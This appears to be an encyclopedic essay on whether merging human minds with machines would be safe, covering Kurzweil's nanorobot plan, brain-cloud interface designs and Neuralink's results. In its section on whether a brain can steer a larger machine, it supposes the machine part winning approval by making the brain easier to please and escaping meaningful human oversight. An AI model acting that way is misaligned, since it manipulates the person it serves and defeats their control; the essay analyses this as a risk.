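# Merging human minds with machines: whether it would be a safe and stable way to expand intelligence

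## What it would mean to merge a human mind with a machine

Merging a human mind with a machine would mean joining a brain to a computer so closely that the two plan and act as one thinking system. The aim is to expand the person's intelligence. Interest in the idea comes mostly from worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters argue that if machines are going to outthink people, people should try to become more intelligent along with them. Critics doubt that much of the original person would remain.

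In a *merge*, a person's thinking, such as planning, would run partly in the brain and partly in a machine, and the person might be unable to tell which of the two a given thought came from. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plan, reads the answer and then decides what to do is using a tool, however capable the chatbot is.

Nobody has merged a human mind with a machine. As of 2026, the closest examples are a small number of patients with electrodes in or on their brains. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, follows one of them, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons (nerve cells), which lets Arbaugh move a cursor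 by thinking about where it should go. The implant carries his intention out to a laptop, but the thinking about which chess piece to move still happens in his head, so Vance's description of AI "fused right into his brain" overstates the connection.

### Reading, writing and bandwidth

Arbaugh's implant is a *brain-computer interface*, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Definitions differ on which way the signals must travel. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, defines the term as electronic systems, in the brain or on the head, that let people control computers and robots with brain signals. This covers only signals leaving the brain. The National Academies' *Brain-Machine and Related Neural Interface Technologies*, the record of a 2022 workshop, includes both devices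 that *read* the brain by capturing and decoding its electrical signals and devices that *write* to it by electrical stimulation.

A merge would need to both read from the brain and write to it, and most of the danger to a person's values would come from the writing. At least one implant already does both in a single patient. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient whose CorTec implant stimulates the brain to help movement recover and lets the patient control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of an implant doing both. The stimulation is a therapy, though, and carries no ideas from the computer to the patient.

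How closely brain and machine could work together depends partly on *bandwidth*, the amount of information a connection carries per second. It is measured in bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a plug into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the optic nerve already carries visual signals, and Vinge thought it would be vastly harder to add a fast connection alongside the brain's existing pathways. He doubted that inserting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain would work, and wondered instead about animal experiments in which the grid was present while the embryo's brain was still forming.

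*Wetware* is living neural tissue viewed as a component of a computing system, alongside hardware (electronics) and software (programs). A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It could in principle be a machine or a person with expanded intelligence. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want.

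### Three uses that people confuse

In 2021, the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three things people may mean when they discuss brain interfaces and AI together. The first is enhancement, in which the interface makes a person cleverer or supplies a new sense, and no AI takes part in the thinking. The second is merging a human mind with an AI. The third, more modest, is using people's brain data to help align an AI system that stays entirely separate from them. Developers now teach AI systems what people want largely through text and ratings. A rater who can only click "good" or "bad" might, if wearing sensors, also show signs of amusement, disgust or doubt, and the system could learn from those too. Researchers would first have to work out which signals correspond to which feelings.

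These uses require very different technology. Using brain data for alignment only requires reading from the brain, and sensors outside the skull might be enough. Enhancement and merging also require writing to the brain, and probably far better implants than any that exist now. The risks also differ, since recording a volunteer's brain activity in a laboratory leaves their mind unchanged.

Strictly speaking, Arbaugh's implant does none of these things. It restores an ability he lost, and other current implants have similar aims. About 120 people in China had carried an implant for more than a month by November 2026, according to the trade site 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). The first invasive interface approved for sale, in March 2026, controls an air-driven glove for people with spinal injuries in the neck. Results from such patients provide only indirect evidence about merging.

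### Four routes to a merge

Electrodes are the route to merging that has been tried in patients. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews implants that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in the brain's veins. The studies it covers report surgical and wound complications, effects of stimulation, changes in the devices themselves, and the loss of functions that patients had come to depend on. These studies are small, some count the same patients twice, and long-term follow-up is patchy. Tu does not call any of the designs generally safe. The review assesses medical safety, and a merged mind could pass all its checks and still be dangerous to other people.

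Nanoscale devices would be small enough to reach neurons without surgery. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long expected that nanorobots in the brain will link it to computers. In September 2026 he became an adviser to the startup Subsense. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that its interface involves snorting nanoparticles.

A merged mind could also grow by adding living neurons. Surgeons might graft them into the brain, or engineers might keep them outside it and wire them in. Because new neurons work on the same principles as old ones, they might disturb the mind less than a computer program would.

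The most radical route is stepwise replacement, in which artificial parts replace brain tissue piece by piece until none of the original is left. It ends in *uploading*, the transfer of a brain's workings to a computer that then runs them. Uploading could also happen all at once, by scanning and copying a whole brain. The routes can follow one another. Kurzweil expects interfaces first, then nanorobots, then full uploading, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine at least as able as people in all areas).

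Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising proposal for enhancing people. A partly biological mind is limited by the speed of its biological part, whereas an uploaded one could move to faster hardware, and its keepers could record or alter any part of it at once. They also note that such precise self-modification brings new kinds of danger. These dangers are hard to separate from the benefits, because a mind that is easy to upgrade is also easy to change in other ways.

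### From Licklider to EXTRO-5

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) set out an early and mild version of the idea. He hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot do without each other. His reasons were practical. In 1957 he had logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he then understood at a glance, and more hours converting other people's measurements to a common form. A computer could do that work while a person asked the questions and judged the answers.

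For this, Licklider wanted shared computers, larger memories and better input and output equipment, so he was describing what would now be called a human-machine team, in which a person and a machine work on one task. He did see the problem that later writers would try to solve with implants, which is that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices" compared with fast, accurate computers. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the period of symbiosis before then would last 15 years, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

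Vinge gave the idea its more ambitious form in the 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, an event he called the Singularity. One way this could happen was for interfaces to become "so intimate" that their users would count as superhuman, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely easier than building AI, though he didn't want AI research to stop. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so engineers could build on a working human without having to understand intelligence from scratch.

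Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a reply to this from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that it is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and well. They answer that a person who knows no architecture does better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. That supports copying a brain more than extending one, which is what Vinge had in mind. So far, the builders of separate machines are well ahead, while the implants of 2026 move cursors and gloves.

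Vinge had hoped that discussing amplification would reveal clearly safer approaches, but he admitted that it had not. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved to compete with each other over millions of years, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This challenges the usual assumption that keeping a human in the system makes it safe.

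The Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to extend human life and abilities, planned a discussion of merging with machines for its EXTRO-5 conference in San Jose, California, in June 2001. The press release in the Foresight Institute's *Extro-5 Conference Coming in June* (2001) lists "Machine Super-Intelligence — Threat or Opportunity?" among the themes. More (2001), the conference chair, divides that theme into two discussions in *EXTRO-5*, a message requesting comments on the plans. One was about whether people could constrain future AIs. The other, "Convergent or divergent super-intelligence?", was about the question "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?" Superintelligence would be convergent if it grew out of people and divergent if it developed separately. Kurzweil and Vinge were on the list of possible speakers.

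Merging probably wouldn't avoid the problem of constraining AIs, though this division, which is a natural one, makes it seem that it would. Once a machine does much of a merged mind's thinking, somebody still has to solve the alignment problem for that part of the mind by making sure its goals match the person's.

### Four tests

Whether a merge would be a safe and stable way to expand intelligence comes down to four questions.

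People's values change over a lifetime, often in welcome ways, but merging with a machine could cause *value drift*, a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on how the machine part works. An extension that has the same basic architecture as the brain and integrates gradually might leave a person roughly human-like, with their original values. Programs very unlike a brain could substantially change how the brain itself works, and even smaller differences might produce what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". The claim that a brain-like extension could preserve a person's values is about what is possible in principle, and no one has made such an extension.

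A person whose brain is connected to a machine may not fully control the connection. The interface has a manufacturer, and its software may need updates from someone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that in a society of uploads, an attacker who seized the hardware could replace the mind running on it with a copy of one loyal to the attacker. Nobody could replace a living brain that way, but a device that writes to the brain would give an intruder, a company or a government a means of access that no one has now.

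How an expanded mind would behave is a separate question from whether the person's values survive, because someone could keep exactly the same values and do far more harm with greater powers. Vinge's remark about fang and talon is relevant to this question. So is Sotala and Yampolskiy's point about enhancement in general, that people who are better at solving problems are also better at developing dangerous technologies.

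The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whose argument Sotala and Yampolskiy report, holds that the human part of a merged mind cannot last under competition, because electronics could have so much more processing power than a brain that the human part would become insignificant. Suppose the machine part begins equal to the brain and keeps doubling while the brain stays the same. After *n* doublings, the *biological share*, meaning the fraction of the merged mind's thinking that the original brain does, is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). It falls from one half at the start to about 3 per cent after five doublings and less than 0.1 per cent after ten. Kurzweil, who favours direct connection, has made the same argument and concluded that direct connection would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

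The human part of a merged mind could do little of the thinking and still have a large say in its decisions. The people in Licklider's account did little of the calculating but set all the goals. However, a mind that stops to consult its slower human part may lose to one that doesn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over one skill after another to modules with no consciousness, until they experience nothing at all. These people would outcompete everyone unwilling to do the same.

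A merge is *safe* if the person's values survive, nobody can use the connection to harm the person, and the expanded mind behaves well towards others. It is *stable* if the values survive and the human part lasts. Both definitions include values because a sudden change in them could make an expanded mind dangerous at once, and a slow change could turn it over decades into something the original person would have refused to become. A merge can have one property without the other. If a tyrant merged with a machine and kept the same ambitions and the same brain for centuries, the merge would be stable but very unsafe.

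An implant can break, a program can have a security hole, and a person can turn cruel. These problems are familiar, but when hardware, software and a brain are joined, a fault in one can change another. A software update might alter what someone wants, and that person would have to judge the change with the same brain it had altered.

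## Kurzweil's proposal to link the brain to computers with nanorobots

Ray Kurzweil has set out the best-known plan for merging minds with machines, in two books published nineteen years apart. Robots too small to see would reach the brain through the blood and connect it wirelessly to artificial networks far larger than the brain. Nobody has built such a robot, but other researchers have drawn up a design for one, and a few laboratories have put tiny electronic devices into animals, so parts of the plan can be checked. It is harder to say what the person would contribute once the artificial networks did nearly all the thinking.

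### The plan and its dates

The proposal is partly meant to stop AI from becoming a rival. The physicist Stephen Hawking had called for a direct connection between brain and computer, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with him about how fast machine intelligence was advancing.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected nanorobots to be used first for medicine and later for enhancement. He predicted that by about 2030 they would enter the brain through the bloodstream, without surgery, and settle in its capillaries, the finest blood vessels. They would not have to touch neurons to interact with them. Kurzweil pointed to "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which could detect a nearby neuron firing, make it fire or stop it from firing.

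The robots could create virtual reality by replacing signals from the senses with artificial ones. Kurzweil thought their most important use was to expand the mind. The brain has about a hundred trillion slow connections between neurons, and the robots would begin by adding fast wireless ones. Later they could create other new connections, block existing ones and add entirely nonbiological networks.

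In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil specifies that the connection would run from the upper ranges of the neocortex, the brain's layered outer sheet, to remote computers in the cloud. Layers of virtual neurons there would extend the cortex and allow more abstract thought. In an interview in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he compares this to the way a phone becomes far more capable by using the cloud.

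Kurzweil's predicted dates have barely changed. He expects a machine to be able to pass for a person in a text conversation by 2029. He expects brains to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s, and the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then. By 2045, he predicts, people will have extended their minds many millions of times over, which is what he means by the Singularity. His 2005 book gave a bigger figure, billions of times by the 2040s, though he may not have been measuring quite the same thing. He also expected uploading to become feasible in the late 2030s, but thought the main transition would be more gradual.

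Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. When he wrote the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. This trend is good evidence about computers but much weaker evidence about robots that work inside living tissue, where his record is poor. In the 2005 book, he expected virtual reality for all the senses during the 2020s, and at the end of 2026 nobody has anything like it. The Nautilus review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends.

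Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have been far more accurate than his forecasts about nanorobots. If that continues, machines more intelligent than people could exist for years before anyone can connect a brain to them, and the merger would come too late to do what Hawking wanted.

### Why he thinks the result would still be us

In the 2005 book, an imaginary environmentalist called Bill objects that replacing a brain with something better leaves you with a machine. He points out that a car travels faster than a person, but nobody thinks it is human. Kurzweil answers that people already replace parts of their bodies and brains with devices, and asks where Bill would draw the line. He also thinks Bill is picturing today's crude machines. In *The Six Epochs*, the book's opening chapter, Kurzweil says the human quality that will remain is the drive to reach beyond present limits, which a merged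 mind would certainly have.

He argues from descent too. Machine intelligence should count as human, he says, because it comes entirely from human-machine civilisation and engineers will have modelled it partly on the brain. This proves too much. A separate AI that people built and trained on human writing would meet much the same standard, even if it were indifferent to everyone alive. The drive to exceed limits is no safeguard either, since a mind could have it along with any goals at all. Kurzweil's may be a reasonable way to use the word "human", but it leaves open whether the merged mind would care about the things the person cared about. (Whether the same person would survive the change is a further question, about identity.)

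According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil doubts that anyone can yet guarantee a safe AGI, and thinks the best hope is to foster good values in society, because machines closely integrated with society will reflect them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that some machines might never adopt such values, whatever their surroundings. This risk is more serious in a merge, because the machine would take part in the person's own thinking.

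### A design for the robots

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) gives the idea some engineering detail. The paper is not entirely independent of Kurzweil, who thanks Amara Angelica in his 2024 book as one of his team. Its design has three kinds of robot. An "endoneurobot" of 10 cubic micrometres, about two thousandths of a millimetre across, would sit inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, where the neuron's electrical pulse usually starts. A "gliabot" of the same size would sit in each of the roughly 85 billion glial cells, which support the neurons, and would help to pass on data. "Synaptobots" of half a cubic micrometre would monitor the roughly 240 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

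Medical staff would inject the robots into the bloodstream. Capillaries in the brain are typically 40 micrometres apart, so every neuron is near a capillary. To leave the blood, the robots would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's vessels, through gaps or by squeezing between cells as white blood cells do. Because synaptobots could safely move only about a micrometre per second inside a neuron, about a trillion carrier robots would deliver them, each making about ten round trips with 24 synaptobots at a time.

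The robots would report every pulse at every synapse, about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. The data would travel through optical fibres in the head to transmitters in or near the skull, then to a supercomputer and the cloud. According to Martins and colleagues, a transatlantic internet cable carries 160 trillion bits per second, so one brain would fill about 345 such cables. They propose to select only the data relevant to a given use, but that requires knowing which signals matter, and Kurzweil says in the Engadget interview that nobody understands the neocortex perfectly yet. A signal also takes about 90 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back, long enough for the fastest neurons to fire 70 times, so computers acting as extra layers of cortex would have to be nearby or do only the slower kinds of thinking.

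The robots also have to fit inside the brain. The design assumes that foreign devices can safely take up 1 to 10 per cent of an organ's volume, a limit from an earlier book by Robert Freitas, who co-wrote the paper. With one robot per synapse, the synaptobots alone take up about 9 per cent of the brain. The optical fibres add 30 cubic centimetres, and if they lie inside the brain, the total is about 11 per cent, slightly over the limit. A version in which each synaptobot monitors ten synapses would need only about 3 per cent, so lack of space probably doesn't rule the design out.

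Manufacturing the robots might be an obstacle. They would consist of diamond-like material from a "nanofactory", a machine that builds objects with molecular precision, which nobody has made. Kurzweil has also described robots made from strands of DNA, in a talk that Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*. In 2019, Martins and colleagues thought a working interface was conceivable within 20 to 30 years, which means 2039 at the earliest.

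Nearly all of the paper's detail concerns reading the brain. It also promises a great deal from writing to the brain, including skills that people could "inject" instead of practising, but it does not explain how a robot at a synapse would deliver a signal, or how anyone would know which signals produce the ability to play the piano.

### What exists now

Three devices come closest to parts of this plan, and all are far smaller or softer than the wire electrodes now implanted in patients.

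| Device | Size | Power | Reads or writes | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural dust | Planned grains of 10–100 micrometres; first animal version a few millimetres long | Ultrasound | Reads | Rats (nerve and muscle) |
| Injectable mesh | Under 1 micrometre thick, centimetres across | Wires to outside equipment | Reads and writes | Mice |
| MIT cell-electronics implants | Smaller than a cell | Near-infrared light | Writes | Mice |
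| Synaptobots (design only) | Under 1 micrometre across | Not worked out | Reads; writing not worked out | Nothing |

Neural dust is a proposal to scatter thousands of tiny sensors through the brain. Each would reflect ultrasound differently depending on the activity of nearby neurons. The proposal uses ultrasound because it can deliver over ten million times as much power as radio waves to such small sensors. However, the sensors need a transmitter under the skull, so the plan still involves surgery. When engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea in rats in 2016, their device had billions of times the volume of a synaptobot, and they placed it on a nerve and a muscle, outside the brain.

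The injectable mesh is the best evidence that brain tissue can tolerate electronics for a long time. A needle as thin as a tenth of a millimetre pushes the rolled-up mesh into the brain, where it unfolds. Martins and colleagues cite work in which such meshes monitored and stimulated individual neurons for eight months or more, and stayed in brain tissue for at least a year without the chronic immune reaction and scarring that ordinary implants cause. But the mesh covers only a small part of the brain, and implanting it still requires a hole in the skull.

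The third device follows Kurzweil's route most closely. In 2025 a team led by Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attached microscopic electronic devices to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected the cells into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices out of the blood and into an inflamed region of the brain. Near-infrared light then powered the devices, which stimulated neurons with a precision of about 30 micrometres.

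This is real progress because it shows that electronics can reach the brain through the blood and work once there. But living cells guided them by heading for inflammation, which a healthy cortex doesn't have. The precision is also well short of what Martins and colleagues want. In the human neocortex, a sphere with a radius of 30 micrometres holds about five neurons and tens of thousands of synapses. The light also powers every device it reaches, so targeting a single neuron would require further invention.

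### Heat, immune reactions and removal

Martins and colleagues list low power and low heat among their aims without giving a budget for either, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the heat. Each synaptobot would carry a processor capable of about 100 million operations per second, so 242 trillion of them could perform 2.4 × 10²² operations per second. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat an ordinary computer gives off when it erases one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If each operation erased just one bit, the robots running at full speed would give off at least 72 watts inside the skull, compared with 15 to 25 watts for the whole brain.

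Real operations erase many bits, and real chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Keeping the robots idle most of the time, or using a tenth as many, would save energy. But someone would have to show that the robots could still do their job, and explain how power would reach them.

The authors expect no immune reaction if the robots are well designed, but the evidence they cite on simpler particles is discouraging. At least 90 per cent of nanoparticles injected into a vein lodge in other organs instead of reaching the brain. Some types may damage the brain's dopamine and serotonin systems, which affect mood and motivation. Such damage could change what a person wants even before the interface is in use.

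Kurzweil says that the robots could leave on command, so the process would be easily reversible. This is more plausible for robots in the capillaries, where he puts them, than for trillions of robots inside neurons, and a broken robot might not respond to the command. Even a perfect removal would take away connections that the person had been thinking with, perhaps for years. Patients in the studies Tu reviewed lost modest functions they had come to depend on. Removing the robots after a merge might take away most of a person's mind, and the person would have to decide whether to remove them while the machine was still part of that mind.

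### The shrinking biological share

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, de Garis's objection would still apply, and better machinery would strengthen it. He sees no point in including the human part because it becomes insignificant.

The decline in the biological share is easy to miss if the machine part starts small. If it starts at 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, instead of equal to it, and doubles every year, the biological share after *n* years is 1/(1 + 0.01 × 2ⁿ).

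| Years | Machine capacity (brain = 1) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 61% |
| 7 | 1.28 | 44% |
| 10 | 10.2 | 9% |
| 17 | 1,311 | 0.08% |

For the first six years the brain does most of the thinking, and the person could easily conclude that the arrangement is under control. The machine part overtakes the brain in the seventh year, and after 17 years the brain does less than a thousandth of the thinking. The opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book has a parable with similar arithmetic. Lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, so the owner thinks it safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. Kurzweil meant this as a warning to people who underestimate technology, but it applies equally to his own proposal.

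Under Kurzweil's 2024 timetable, the biological share of the combined mind would start out smaller than in the example. If the artificial part already has thousands of times the brain's capacity when the two are first connected, that share starts below 0.1 per cent.

Slower growth only postpones the result. Kurzweil puts the doubling time for computing per dollar at about sixteen months, which would move the crossover to the ninth year and the fall below 0.1 per cent to about the twenty-third. The date depends more on the brain's own capacity. Martins and colleagues cite estimates of the brain's data rate from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits per second, a range of about 61 doublings, so at one doubling a year the crossover date is uncertain by about six decades.

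The growth could also stop, as exponential growth in the real world eventually does. And the connection between the brain and the hardware has to widen as the hardware grows more powerful. If it stays narrow, the extra capacity never becomes part of the merged mind, and the person has to deal with a very powerful separate machine.

Kurzweil accepts most of this. In his 2005 book, he estimates that biological thinking runs at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, and he expects that figure to hardly change while machines keep improving. He rejects only the conclusion, because he counts the machine part as human too. His answer to de Garis therefore depends on the argument from descent, which gives no reason to think that anyone's values would carry over.

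### Whether a small part can steer the whole

A better answer is that the brain could still set the goals, as people did in Licklider's account. The brain's own structure gives this some support, because a small minority of its neurons can strongly influence what the rest of it does. Martins and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, 19 per cent are in the cerebral cortex, and only 0.8 per cent are elsewhere. That 0.8 per cent includes the neurons of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which help regulate hunger, thirst and sleep.

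The comparison is imperfect. The cortex can overrule hunger, and people have fasted to death for a cause. These regions also evolved together and their proportions are fairly stable, whereas the machine part of a merged mind would keep doubling.

The brain could steer a much larger machine only if the machine's goals didn't conflict with the brain's. But if engineers could build such a machine, a well-behaved separate AI might do most of what people want from a merge.

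The brain would also have to understand its options. Kurzweil says that, for some tasks, technology already produces results that people cannot understand. If the machine part narrows a million plans to three, it has made most of the decision, even if the brain picks the final one.

A more basic difficulty is that the machine could change what the brain wants. Kurzweil's robots can suppress the firing of neurons and produce the brain activity that goes with emotions. If the machine part learns from the brain's approval, it could earn that approval by making better plans or by making the brain easier to please. A training process that rewards whatever wins approval could lead to the second even if the machine had no hostility toward the brain. Letting the brain steer is useful only if the brain's values are protected from the machine, and a connection that can write anywhere in the cortex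 makes that protection very difficult.

Relying on the brain also slows the merged mind. If one step in a thousand has to wait for the brain, and the machine does all the others instantly, the merged mind can run at most a thousand times faster than the brain alone. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. By Kurzweil's figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and electronics at several billion, a ratio of about ten million. A rival machine that didn't use a brain could therefore be about ten thousand times faster than the merged mind.

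The merged mind could narrow the speed gap by consulting its brain less often. If it did so at only one step in ten million, it would run at half its rival's speed. Consulting the brain that rarely might be enough for the person to set broad aims, if the machine interpreted them as the person would, but it would be far too little for the person to notice when the machine misinterpreted them.

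## Neuralink and how much information a brain implant can carry

Elon Musk argues for brain implants because he thinks people communicate too slowly to keep up with AI. People take in information quickly through their eyes, but they can answer a computer only by typing, talking or tapping a screen. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk's 2018 complaint that "you just can't communicate through your fingers". He wanted Neuralink, the company he founded in 2016, to build a faster connection. He also claims that merging would solve the alignment problem, but his argument about speed is easier to test.

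Neuralink made the implant in Noland Arbaugh's head, and by November 2026 more than thirty people had received one. Their results show how fast a person can send signals through electrodes. For Musk to be right, people must also form thoughts faster than their fingers can express them.

### How the implant moves a cursor

The implant is a coin-sized disc that sits in a hole in the skull. Its 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, carry a total of 1,024 electrodes into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. When a paralysed person tries to move their hand, the neurons in this area still fire, even though the hand doesn't move.

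When a neuron fires, the voltage beside it jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump is called a *spike*. Each electrode measures the voltage about 20,000 times per second, and a chip in the implant picks out the spikes and discards most of the rest. The implant then sends the result by radio to a laptop or phone.

A program there, called the *decoder*, turns spikes into movement. To train it, the user watches a cursor and imagines moving it while the program records how often each electrode picks up spikes. If one electrode picks up 30 spikes per second when the user tries to move right and 10 when the user tries to move left, the program gives that electrode a positive weight for rightward movement. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's speed in each direction is a weighted sum of the spike counts from all the electrodes, recalculated many times a second. The user watches the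 cursor and corrects its path, so feedback still reaches the brain through the eyes.

Very little of the recorded data ends up as cursor control. At 10 bits per measurement, 1,024 electrodes produce about 200 million bits per second, but the radio can send only about 1 million bits per second, and the user controls the cursor at around 8. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, warns that people call all three rates "bandwidth". An engineer can increase the number of electrodes a thousandfold without increasing what the user can express by nearly as much.

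### Arbaugh and the patients after him

Neuralink measures cursor control with Webgrid, a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it. Picking one square out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so the score is roughly:

bits per second = log₂ *N* × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

The public version of the game has 30 × 30 squares, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, so each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. A player with no wrong clicks would need about 49 correct ones a minute to score 8 bits per second. Because the game chooses the target, the score measures how well someone can point and is a poor guide to how fast they can think.

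Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session, a record for cursor control with an implant, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). He later reached 8.0, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Before the operation, he had used a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. He had to be sitting up, and a carer had to put the stick in place. With the implant, he could play computer games lying in bed, and he used it for 69 hours in one week.

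In the weeks after the surgery, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and his best daily score fell to about 2. Arbaugh said 85 per cent of the threads had detached, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the implant, but its medical team wanted to avoid another brain operation. The engineers instead made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons, and his score rose back to about 8.

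This recovery suggests that pointing does not require much bandwidth. Only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's implant was working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. If that refers to electrodes, he had between 100 and 150 working, and he still came close to the speed of an engineer with a mouse. More electrodes could not have improved his pointing much. They would probably matter more for harder tasks, such as controlling every finger of a robotic hand.

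When operating on the second patient, Alex, the surgical team reduced the brain's movement and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's next *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no thread retraction, though only 39 per cent of his electrodes worked. Alex moved a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant, and on the second day he designed a mount for its charger.

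Alex also plays shooting games. He used to play with a mouth-operated joystick, which he could use either to move or to aim. Now he moves with the joystick while aiming with the implant. This is a small example of what Musk has in mind, because the implant gives Alex a second channel that works alongside the first. However, players with two working hands can already move and aim at the same time.

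Neuralink's implant had 21 users by January 2026, and several had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically manage with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. The best score by anyone at Neuralink is 17.1, on a slightly larger grid.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, able-bodied people using a mouse scored only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second on a different pointing task. With Brainfingers, which reads signals from a headband, they scored less than 0.5. Electrodes inside the brain are much better than a headband for pointing, and the best Neuralink users are now about as fast as ordinary mouse users.

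In autumn 2026 Neuralink connected the implant to Grok, the assistant made by Musk's AI business. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink, insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) reports that disabled users can make phone calls and control Grok by thought. Users still have to compose a request, and the answer comes back through their eyes or ears, so Grok remains a tool that they operate without hands. The headline, which says that Neuralink has connected the human brain to Grok, makes this sound like a merge.

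On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its LINK study, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial supplies the main evidence when a company asks to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The FDA has approved only the trial, and the implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The announcement didn't give the number of participants or an end date.

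### Turning attempted speech into words

Most people talk faster than they type, so several academic groups have tried to decode speech instead of cursor movements. They put electrodes in or on the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box. A program estimates which sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model picks the words that best fit those sounds.

Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute and a 2023 speech implant that reached 62 words per minute. Also in 2023, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute with electrodes on the brain's surface. Both speech systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. An English narrator comfortably speaks at about 160 words per minute, so even the faster system ran at about half that speed.

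Accuracy has improved more than speed since then. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, received an implant from a team at the University of California, Davis, which reported in 2024 that he was conversing at about 32 words per minute. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that for two years he used it every day without researchers present and worked full time. For someone losing the ability to speak, being understood almost every time probably matters more than a few extra words per minute.

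In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, so a team in Shanghai gave a woman with ALS a second implant to read the signals for tone. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports about 80 characters per minute with over 95 per cent accuracy when she tried to speak aloud, and about 110 with over 90 per cent accuracy when she spoke silently. At one and a half characters per word, those rates are roughly 50 and 75 words per minute.

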